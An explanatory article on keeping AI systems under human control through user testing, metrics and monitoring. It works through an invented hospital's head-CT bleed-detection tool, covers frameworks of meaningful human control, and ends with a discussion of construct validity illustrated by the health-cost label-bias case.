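# Keeping AI systems under human control through user testing and monitoring

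## Human control, user testing and monitoring: the terms and an example

Human control of an AI system is the ability of people to direct, limit, correct or stop it. Research on the subject grew out of older work on how people supervise automatic machinery in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. To keep this control, people have to decide what the system is for and how to measure whether it serves that purpose. They also have to test it with the people who will use it, check its output, keep measuring once it is in use, and change it when the results are poor.

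An example makes all of this easier to follow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers four systems, used in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. The radiology system is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Its task is narrow and usually has a right answer, and many people are involved.

### A tool that flags bleeding in head CT scans

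A bleed inside the skull can kill within hours, and a CT scan is usually the first way to look for one. Someone then has to read the scan, and reports tend to be delayed at night, when there are many patients, or when few staff are working. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* attributes the interest in AI tools for detecting these bleeds to such delays in emergency radiology.

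The software takes in the series of images and returns a flag for a suspected bleed, a probability score and a coloured overlay on the suspect region, sometimes with a draft report. A flag moves the scan up the worklist, the queue radiologists pick their next case from. The radiologist reads the images, accepts or ignores the flag, and signs the report that emergency doctors and neurosurgeons act on. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system.

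The two errors that matter most are missed bleeds and false alarms. A missed bleed delays treatment, and the absence of a flag may reassure a tired reader who would otherwise have looked again. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, including the absence of a warning, over other evidence. A false alarm does less harm in any one case, but it takes up time. In one study covered by the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, radiologists' median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds on scans that the software had wrongly flagged. Gaube and colleagues list patient movement, recent surgery and calcium deposits as likely causes of error. Sometimes the images never reach the server.

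### Putting numbers on it

A metric is a number people use to judge how well a system performs. In an invented example, a hospital scans 1,000 heads a month, and 100 of them have a bleed. The tool flags 90 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 that have none. Its sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that it flags, is 90 per cent. Its specificity, the share of bleed-free scans that it leaves alone, is also 90 per cent. Yet half of its 180 flags are false, and the radiologists would probably notice that figure first.

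Real tools show the same tension. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* gives counts for three products over more than 15 months of routine use. One flagged 565 of 580 bleeds (97 per cent) and raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the scans without a bleed. Another flagged 264 of 283 (93 per cent), with false alarms on about 8 per cent. The products processed different sets of scans, so these figures cannot rank them, but they do show that a tool can look better on one metric and worse on another.

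All these counts depend on ground truth, the correct answer against which people judge an output, and somebody has to produce it. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, did so for 2,960 scans, 10.5 per cent of them with bleeds, by combining the original radiology report with a second reading by a radiologist with seven years' experience. The second reading is worthwhile because the original report can miss bleeds. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* includes bleeds that the software marked but the radiologist left out of the report. If the researchers had treated the report alone as ground truth, they would have counted those correct flags as false alarms.

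A tool's accuracy on a set of scans doesn't show what happens when a doctor works with it. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial detector with a first-year radiology resident on consecutive emergency patients, so its results describe each of them separately. A user test is a study in which people like the intended users do realistic tasks with the system. Here, several residents would read scans at their usual screens with the detector's flags showing, and the study would check whether their reports improved and what they did when a flag was wrong.

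Antulov and colleagues took all their scans from one scanner over three months. Hospitals replace scanners, change their imaging protocols and start to receive different patients. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answers, that can degrade performance. Suppose the invented hospital installs a new scanner and sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 per cent. That is ten more unflagged bleeds a month, spread over a dozen radiologists, and quite possibly none of them would see a pattern. Monitoring, the repeated measurement of a system after it has gone into use, exists to find such changes. (Gaube and colleagues use the verb more broadly, for any watching of the system, a radiologist's look at a single flag included.)

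### Who does the overseeing

Human oversight is the assigned work of watching an AI system and intervening to reduce harm, and an overseer is any person assigned to do it. Gaube and colleagues insist that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by naming the overseers, training them and giving them a place in its structure.

Their framework separates two layers. The task layer includes the reading of head scans, the software, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and computer systems. The oversight layer monitors all of this and has its own goals, tools, staff and organisation. Organisation includes whether the senior radiologist has hours set aside for audits and whether front-line colleagues have a way to reach her. The layers describe roles, so one person can appear in both. A radiologist is a user while reading a scan with the tool's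 help, and an overseer when overriding a wrong flag and reporting it.

Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three levels, which look like this in the head CT case:

| Level | Overseers | What they watch, and when | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | Single flags, scores and overlays, against the images and the patient's history; continuously | Ignore or override the output, seek a second opinion, alert the stroke team or neurosurgeons |
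| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times; weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Recalibrate or retrain the model, change the interface, train staff, restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event reports, signs of use outside the approved purpose; at scheduled audits and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

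Overseers at every level monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. A radiologist who sees that the tool has wrongly flagged a scan judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. A clinical safety officer who sees forty such overrides in a month may take the pattern to a committee that limits the tool to certain patients. The levels depend on each other because the radiologist cannot retrain the model and the safety officer is not there when each scan is read.

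This scheme is conceptual, and there is little evidence for it so far. Gaube and colleagues checked that people could fill in their template for the four domains, and they found it useful. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. They did not measure whether organisations that use the template have fewer accidents.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

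Much of the literature classifies oversight by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop supervises and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Each position has a known weakness. Approving every output is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many outputs. Supervision relies on vigilance, which fades. Aggregate review can handle large volumes, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late.

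The spatial picture is loose, though. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test of whether the process would produce an output if a given person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it would, but the person could prevent or change the output, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. Baum and Laux think the step from "the computer acts if a human approves" to "the computer acts unless a human vetoes it in time" is a change of kind, whereas older scales of automation treat it as one more increase in machine authority.

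Under their test, whether a human is in the loop for the CT tool depends on which output is meant. A radiologist must sign every report before it goes out, so the radiologist is in the loop for the report. But the software reorders the worklist by default, and a radiologist who objects can pull a scan forward, which makes them at most a switch. A patient whose bleed the tool has not flagged can therefore wait at the bottom of the queue while the hospital truthfully says that a human is in the loop.

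Baum and Laux also distinguish oversight by whether a person can act before an output takes effect. Someone who reads the logs every week can change only what the system does afterwards, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the label to tutors who read records of students' chats with an AI system and comment on its answers. On these terms, the review of aggregate performance is a delayed way of being on the loop. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory mode, in which people set limits beforehand and revise them with experience. For example, a hospital might keep the tool away from patients who have just had brain surgery.

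Usage outside these papers is not settled. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three traditions. The human's role is to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in the debate on autonomous weapons, and to give feedback that developers use for further training in machine learning. All three roles now apply to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools and whose users often oversee them too. In 2019, the EU's expert group on trustworthy AI used the phrase to mean a "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", according to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. By Baum and Laux's test, a person who is merely able to intervene would be on the loop.

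### Control and oversight

The words "control" and "oversight" cause similar trouble. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They use "control" for operational measures, whether technical or managerial, that people take before or during the system's operation to prevent a failure. Oversight either happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them or give someone an incentive to avoid future ones. They call the two together "supervision". In this sense, a rule that blocks scans from an unapproved scanner is control, while a monthly audit and the hospital's liability for a missed bleed are both oversight.

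The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight to include the ability to intervene. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) concentrates on intervention before an output takes effect. If a radiologist corrects a draft report before signing it, the EDPS would call this oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would call it control.

Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary they draw is not fixed. In their example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, the inspector oversees production if one treats the line and the inspector as two systems, but is a human in the loop if one treats them as a single system. They also allow for "active" oversight, in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when something goes wrong. One therefore learns little from the labels alone, and the distinction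 is most useful as a prompt to ask whether a given safeguard can stop a harm or only record it.

Human control is what people are able to do to a system, and human oversight is work that some of them have been given. Either can exist without the other. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS recounts that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so there was oversight without control. A hospital has control without oversight if its staff may switch the CT tool off at any time but nobody has the job of looking at its error rate. Philosophers use a stricter concept, "meaningful human control", which also requires that the system respond to relevant human reasons and that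 its outcomes be traceable to people who understood their role.

### The cycle

Most discussions of loops concern a single output and the person handling it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the idea to a system's whole life, from requirements and design through deployment and use to governance. In the invented hospital, one full loop might go as follows.

1. State the need. Patients with a bleed should reach a neurosurgeon sooner.
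2. Choose a metric. The hospital settles on sensitivity, which is a proxy: something easy to measure that stands in for what people need.
3. Test with users. Radiologists read a set of scans with the tool running, and the testers make sure that some of the flags are wrong.
4. Check outputs. In daily work the reporting radiologist acts as reviewer, an overseer who checks single outputs before or after they take effect, and compares each flag with the images.
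5. Monitor. Every month the safety officer has a sample of scans read a second time. After the new scanner arrives, sensitivity in the sample drops from 90 to 80 per cent.
6. Correct. The hospital stops using the tool on that scanner and sends the cases to the vendor, which recalibrates the model.
7. Revise the metric. A single figure for the whole hospital had blurred a fault that lay with one machine, so the safety officer now works out sensitivity for each scanner separately.

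## Why safety, reliability and trust are said to depend on human control

The invented hospital could repair its CT tool because people there noticed the fault, traced it to one scanner and were free to stop using the tool on that scanner. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and a pioneer of research on how people use computers, thinks AI systems in general need arrangements like these. Each step of his argument in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) is about the work of a different group of people.

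Engineers make a system reliable by running benchmark tests and by continuing to check the data for errors and bias as the conditions of use change. They also build in audit trails, which investigators can consult after a failure, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Managers make the system safe by creating a culture in which staff report problems, review boards study near misses as well as accidents, and the organisation publishes its failures. Regulators, auditors, insurers and standards bodies review the system from outside, which gives the public grounds to trust it. Shneiderman prefers the word "trustworthy", since people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it.

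In a hospital, these steps would depend on each other. A safety committee cannot properly review a missed bleed if nobody logged what the tool displayed, and an outside auditor will learn little if radiologists are afraid to report their mistakes.

Engineers, managers and regulators can correct or stop the system, but Shneiderman thinks users need control too. He argues that the interface must show them what they are working on, let them act in small reversible steps and tell them what the system has done. He expects people who can predict and steer a system to perform better with it and to take responsibility for the result. But the three steps are mostly about organisations, and a manufacturer could carry out all of them for a device that gives its user no control.

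### Studying people as well as algorithms

Shneiderman's 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces disagreements about AI design to two ways of seeking knowledge. Rationalists, he writes, trust logic, formal methods and fixed categories, and judge an algorithm by its elegance and efficiency. Empiricists watch what happens in messy conditions and revise their beliefs. His examples are Aristotle for rationalism and Leonardo da Vinci, who studied birds in flight, for empiricism. He thinks rationalism dominates AI research and leads developers to rely on data and algorithms when they should work with users and experts in the field.

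This history is rather simplified, since machine-learning researchers also do empirical work when they test their systems on data. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what they should measure, because a CT tool's accuracy on stored scans doesn't show how radiologists will work with it. Shneiderman came to this view after the psychologist Richard Mayer taught him to run experiments on people. He still combines laboratory experiments with observation, usability studies and case studies that follow users at work for weeks.

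Shneiderman's main example of algorithms failing on their own is Google Flu Trends, a project that began in 2008 and tried to predict flu outbreaks from searches for things like tissues and flu medicine. It worked for a while, but then people began to search differently, Google revised its search algorithms, and the predictions became so inaccurate that Google closed the project. To correct this drift, someone had to keep comparing the predictions with actual flu cases and change the model when the two diverged. An override button for health officials would not have corrected it. The example therefore supports Shneiderman's call for continual measurement better than it supports user control.

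Two of the replies in Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI* extend his argument. One endorses constant assessment and criticizes governments for adopting national AI strategies without working out how to measure their success. The other proposes starting from human values and involving people besides the users. That addition matters in the CT case because patients don't use the tool themselves, so a study of radiologists alone could find that they all like the system but miss that it makes certain patients wait longer.

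### The dispute with Pattie Maes

In 1997, Shneiderman defended user control in debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences. They later published excerpts (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Maes argued for software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf without waiting for each command. Shneiderman quotes her as saying that such an agent "can take initiative because it knows what your interests are".

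He argued for direct manipulation, in which users act on objects they see on a screen and immediately see the effect, as when they drag a file into the trash. According to a press release from ACM (1997), the computing society behind one of the conferences, his side argued that direct manipulation had been solving difficult interface problems for two decades. His side also argued that agents work autonomously, whereas most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

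Maes may have disagreed with Shneiderman less than the debate format suggested. Knouf, a student who wrote about the debate for an MIT course, reports that Maes's agents did not have to look human or appear on the screen, and that users would see only their results. Knouf concluded that people would then need direct manipulation to handle those results, and also noticed that Shneiderman took his examples from highly structured domains. This is thin evidence for what Maes thought, but combining agents with direct manipulation is practical. The CT tool searches for bleeds unprompted, as one of Maes's agents would, and puts the results into a worklist that radiologists can see and rearrange by hand.

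A similar argument continues over whether AI is a tool or a teammate. Shneiderman rejects "teammate" outright. The handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* accepts collaboration between people and AI as long as people lead and keep the final authority.

### The ten-level scale

Much of this draws on a scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an invented version of the head CT worklist.

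| Level | What the computer does | The CT worklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A radiologist goes through the requests unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Software lists every waiting scan |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Software picks out five suspicious scans |
| 4 | Suggests one | Software recommends one scan to read next |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The scan moves up when the radiologist clicks "yes" |
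| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The scan moves up after 30 seconds unless the radiologist objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The scan moves up and a flag appears |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | The scan moves up, and only a search of the log reveals it |
| 9 | Informs the person only if it decides to | The software's own rules determine whether a notice appears |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The software orders the queue and nobody can change it |

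Baum and Laux consider the shift from approval to veto a change in kind, and it comes between levels 5 and 6. The tool is at about level 7 when it sorts the worklist and closer to 4 or 5 when it drafts a report, so no single number fits the whole product. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addressed this problem by dividing automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

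Shneiderman objects that this refinement still places automation on a single line, where more automation means less human control, so designers come to think that they must give up one to get the other. He cites the six levels of driving automation from the US Society of Automotive Engineers as a more recent example of the same thinking. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

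### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman's alternative is a chart with automation on one axis and human control on the other. He illustrates it with devices that relieve severe pain, for instance after surgery.

| | Everyday example | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation, low control | Mousetrap | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
| Low automation, high control | Piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose; a lock blocks another for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over some hours |
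| High automation, low control | Airbag | A machine sets the dose from the time of day, activity and body sensors, which cannot measure felt pain |
| High automation, high control | Phone camera | The patient squeezes a trigger and software works out a safe dose; hospital staff watch hundreds of pumps from a control centre |

The camera is probably his clearest case. It sets focus and exposure automatically, but users see the picture before they take it, and if the camera focuses on a bush, they can tap the person standing behind it. The automation does a lot of work without taking away any choice the user cares about.

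The pump is more complicated because several parties control it. The patient decides when to ask for relief, the software limits the dose, and the staff can intervene. Calling this "high control" is a judgement about the whole arrangement. Shneiderman says researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, two designers could place the same pump in different parts of the chart.

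He does not claim that every system should combine high automation with high human control. He accepts full computer control for airbags, anti-lock brakes and implanted defibrillators, which have to act before anyone could intervene. People then have to design and test these devices thoroughly beforehand and monitor them in use. He also expects some tasks to need less human control as their surroundings become standardised, as happened with lifts in their shafts.

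Too much human control can also kill, and some safety devices save lives by taking options away from the person at the controls. Breath-test locks keep drunk drivers from starting their cars. Automatic train controls stop drivers from taking curves too fast, and an interlock prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes. Its automatic flight-control system, MCAS, relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. By his account, the designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. The pilots were responsible for the flight but lacked the knowledge they needed to take control.

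### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) also starts from the question of why having a person present is not enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats used it without an agreed meaning. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop and affects what happens, but few people would say that the soldier meaningfully controls the attack.

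Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility to explain what is missing. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to help a person in the street and still stay indoors, because the phobia prevents them from acting on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and arrive at two conditions.

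The tracking condition requires a system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts. The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A person's belief tracks the truth if they would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. In a well-known example, an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

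For the CT tool, the factual half of tracking means that it would flag a scan if there were a bleed and wouldn't if there were none, across the scanners and patients it will be used with. Suppose the tool has learned that scans from the emergency department's scanner tend to contain bleeds. It could score well on that hospital's past scans and then miss a bleed in an inpatient scanned on another machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to set a reasonable threshold for systems that work with probabilities, so the tool doesn't have to be perfect.

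The other half requires the system to track people's reasons for using it. The hospital bought the software so that radiologists would see the patients in most danger first. If the software sorts scans by the probability of a bleed, a small, stable, obvious bleed could go ahead of a large one that shows up only faintly. The software would be correct about both scans but would fail to track the hospital's reason for buying it. Because the condition applies to people and software together, the hospital could either retrain the software to rank by urgency or let emergency doctors move a deteriorating patient up the queue.

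Tracing requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that this person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. Suppose the tool misses a bleed after the new scanner arrives. The radiologist who signed the report may not have known that sensitivity had dropped, and the manager who connected the scanner may never have asked whether the tool worked with its images. If neither of them understood the risk, and nobody at the vendor did, the radiologist's signature does not satisfy the condition.

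People may also be responsible for what they did or failed to do earlier. A driver too drunk to drive properly is responsible for having started to drink, and a pilot has a duty to check the aircraft before relying on it. By the same reasoning, the manager should have checked the tool before connecting the scanner, and the vendor should have made such a check possible.

Neither condition guarantees good aims. The reasons a system tracks may come from designers or legislators instead of the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, and that people who accept their definition may disagree about which reasons are relevant.

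### From philosophy to design requirements

Engineers cannot carry out an instruction like "respond to moral reasons", so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translate the two conditions into four properties, which they illustrate with automated cars and AI-based hiring. They developed the properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines, and did not test whether systems with these properties do less harm.

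One property is an explicit boundary on use. Carmakers already define the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the question of where it should operate. For the CT tool, the technical part of the boundary might be a list of approved scanners, with software that rejects images from any other. The moral part might be a rule against sending a patient home just because the tool flagged nothing.

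People and software also need compatible models of the task and of each other's limits. If a scan never reaches the server, a radiologist who sees no flag may assume the tool has checked it. A separate "not processed" label would prevent that misunderstanding.

The third property matches responsibility to power. Ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility:

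ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A hospital that holds radiologists responsible for what an AI tool misses must let them overrule it and give them the time and training to do so well. The 737 MAX pilots were responsible for flying the plane safely but were not equipped to overrule its automated system effectively.

The last property is a two-way link between human decisions and the system's behavior. The person who sets the tool's alert threshold should know at the time that the choice will affect patients. Anyone who later investigates a missed bleed should be able to find out who set the threshold and why. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may require more than the original tracing condition does.

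Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, considers who can control a system and from what distance. Users and remote supervisors are closest, followed by designers and trainers, then regulators and society. Users gain control as they learn from experience, while the more distant groups act through software updates, training and rules. For AI diagnosis, Calvert proposes that hospitals decide whether the physician, the hospital or the provider bears ultimate responsibility, that physicians approve a diagnosis before treatment, and that the system alert physicians when its confidence is low.

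The framework is conceptual and includes no data. Calvert finds tracing easier to fit into it than tracking, which depends on the technical design of the AI. For example, a hospital could fill in the whole chart of responsible people and still not know whether its tool was responding to blood or to the scanner.

### Does control make a system safer?

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, distinguish two reasons for wanting human control. It can prevent harmful decisions, and it makes it possible to hold someone accountable. The second benefit can come without the first. For example, a hospital could name a responsible radiologist for every missed bleed without reducing the number of misses.

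Human control could plausibly prevent harm in three ways. A person with enough information, skill and time may stop an error before it does damage. Staff may study past failures and change the system, if they have the records and authority to do so. Managers may take more care at the start if they know they will have to answer for the outcome.

Shneiderman's cases support these mechanisms but don't show how much each contributes. Pilots who had known about MCAS might have overridden it, but a second sensor might have made that unnecessary. Lifts are safe partly because automation replaced the human operator. Passengers choose the floor, but interlocks and triply redundant safety systems protect them whatever they choose. Nobody in his examples varied the amount of human control while holding the rest of the system constant, and experiments would be needed to find out whether reviewers improve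 an AI system's decisions.

Tracking is more closely connected to safety than tracing, the other philosophical condition. A classifier that relies on snow will fail when the background changes, and a CT tool that relies on the scanner will fail when the scanner changes. Tracing mostly determines who is accountable for a failure. Calvert also recommends redundancy, meaning backups in case one part fails, and notes that the theory of meaningful human control did not include it, which is a conspicuous gap if the theory is meant to explain what makes systems safe.

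Safety depends on human control only where the people in control can see a problem and act on it. Where they can't, appointing an overseer mainly determines who is blamed when something goes wrong.

### When the system outperforms its overseer

As Calvert recounts, the engineer Missy Cummings has argued for certifying autonomous weapons instead of requiring meaningful human control over them. People make mistakes when they work with automation, and automated systems already outperform them at various tasks. Cummings thinks authorities should certify such systems to take over those tasks.

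Some arithmetic makes this argument stronger. Suppose a radiologist has the final say on every scan. Let *s* be the tool's sensitivity, *r* the share of its missed bleeds that she catches, and *d* the share of its correct flags that she wrongly dismisses. Her final say increases the number of bleeds found only if

*r*(1 − *s*) > *d* × *s*

In the invented hospital the tool finds 90 bleeds out of 100. If the radiologist catches half of the ten that it misses, she gains five, and she can wrongly dismiss up to five of the 90 correct flags (5.6 per cent) before she does more harm than good. Now suppose a better tool finds 98. Catching half of its misses gains one bleed, and she may wrongly dismiss only one correct flag in 98, or about 1 per cent. The better the system, the fewer mistakes its overseer can afford, and the rarer the errors that she is there to find. (The sum leaves out false alarms,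 which she might still usefully remove.)

Liu and Xu propose giving AI less authority as risk rises. AI could decide low-risk matters alone, people would supervise it on moderate-risk ones, and in high-risk work it would only support a human decision. They recognise that people may rely too heavily on a machine once it is more accurate than they are. But their rule puts the tightest human control where errors do the most harm, and the airbag shows that in some high-risk tasks a human decision would come too late.

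Calvert answers Cummings by treating certification as a form of meaningful human control, because a human certifies the system and the system must still respond to human reasons. This reconciles the two positions, but it stretches "control" to include a system that runs with nobody watching individual decisions. Calvert and Cummings disagree more about when people should act than about whether they should be in charge.

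A better reply to the case for autonomy is that a tool shown to outperform radiologists has done so on particular scans, by a metric that people chose, and may not keep doing so. Google Flu Trends worked until its users and Google's search engine changed. According to Calvert, engineers also lack established methods for certifying that an autonomous system will outperform people in safety-critical work, and have trouble predicting how it will perform in changing environments. Somebody has to check whether a system's certification still holds and be able to withdraw it. A safety officer can do this without reading scans better than the tool does, because a fall in sensitivity shows up over hundreds of cases.

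High automation and high human control can coexist if people give up the veto over each case but keep the power to set limits, measure results and stop the system. The drawback is that monitoring finds a fault only after it has harmed some patients. Monitoring also requires ground truth that does not come from the system, which later scans and operations often provide for head CT. In a task where nobody could establish the right answer independently, the safety officer could not check the system's results, and nobody could show that it outperformed people.

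## How a human need becomes a metric, and how the two come apart

Sensitivity is worth monitoring only if it relates to what patients need, and the hypothetical hospital made several choices before settling on that metric.

| Link in the chain | The CT tool | What the hospital decided |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Patients with a bleed get treatment before it kills or disables them | That these patients come before others in the queue |
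| Concept | Early detection | To treat slow reading as the problem, and not, say, a shortage of surgeons |
| Observable sign | A flag on a scan in which a second reader also sees blood | To trust the second reader, and to count a faint bleed the same as a large one |
| Metric | Sensitivity | To leave false alarms out |
| Threshold | The hospital stops using the tool if sensitivity falls below 85 per cent | How many unflagged bleeds it will put up with |

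A more familiar metric is accuracy, the share of all scans that the tool gets right. Out of 1,000 scans, 100 of which contain a bleed, the tool correctly flags 90 of the bleeds and leaves 810 bleed-free scans unflagged, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. A program that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy, because it would be right about the 900 bleed-free scans, but it would miss all 100 bleeds.

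The number of missed bleeds is a closer measure of the need, provided the hospital includes bleeds that the final report missed. If the tool overlooks a bleed but the radiologist catches it, the patient waits somewhat longer in the queue. If the radiologist wrongly dismisses a bleed that the tool flagged, the patient goes home untreated, yet the case still counts as a success in the tool's sensitivity score.

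Time from scan to treatment is closer still, but the tool may have no effect on much of it. Suppose a scan waits an hour for a reading and the patient then waits three hours for an operating theatre. A tool that halves the first wait cuts the total by only an eighth. The average also leaves out patients who were never treated because nobody found their bleed. A tool that missed all the difficult cases could therefore make the average look better.

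Another metric is the number of unnecessary interventions, such as a repeat scan or a transfer to another hospital after a false alarm. The hospital could reduce this number to zero by ignoring every flag, so it means little unless someone also checks how many bleeds were missed.

The tool also has a threshold of its own, the probability above which it flags a scan, and there is a moral judgement inside it. Let *M* be the harm of leaving a bleed unflagged and *F* the harm of a false alarm. If the tool's probabilities are right, flagging a scan with probability *p* of a bleed does less expected harm than leaving it alone when

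*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A hospital that considers an unflagged bleed 19 times as bad as a false alarm should flag every case with an estimated chance of a bleed above 5 per cent. If it considers an unflagged bleed only 4 times as bad, the cut-off should be 20 per cent. An engineer who leaves the cut-off at 50 per cent, probably without asking a doctor, is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad.

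### Construct validity

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they have long worried about whether test scores reflect them. Construct validity is how well a metric measures what it is meant to measure. It matters just as much for "health need" or "helpfulness". A valid metric should agree with other signs of the same thing and stay the same when only irrelevant things change. People with equal needs should also get equal scores.

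Sensitivity can fail these checks. Suppose the hospital drops its second reading and takes the radiologists' own reports as ground truth. If tired radiologists begin to overlook the same faint bleeds as the tool, the hospital no longer counts those bleeds as misses, so measured sensitivity goes up even though patients are worse off.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers of medical models check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Its example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had examined this algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

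### Health cost in place of health need

The care programmes offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complicated conditions. Places were scarce, so the algorithm gave every patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th for a place.

Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had one algorithm's inputs, predictions and training target, along with later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among patients whose scores were at the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

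The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the next year's medical spending about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the predictions against spending would have found little wrong. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year, because they received less care. All the patients had insurance, and the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

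They then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. Predicting only avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, raised the share to 21.0 per cent, and predicting the number of chronic conditions that flared up raised it to 26.7 per cent. The last model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for the total-cost model.

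Doctors had the final say on enrolment for many patients, but this made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores. When the researchers tested that gap, they found it could be due to chance.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that this was one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But cost was a common target. The Society of Actuaries had also judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. Researchers now call the problem label bias (a label is what a model learns to predict), and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the health-cost algorithm as a well-known case.

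### Who should choose the need

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost as the metric reasonable, since saving money was part of the programmes' purpose. An insurer who wants to cut spending and a patient who wants her diabetes under control can disagree about whether the same risk score is valid. They want it to measure different things, so no statistical test will settle their disagreement.

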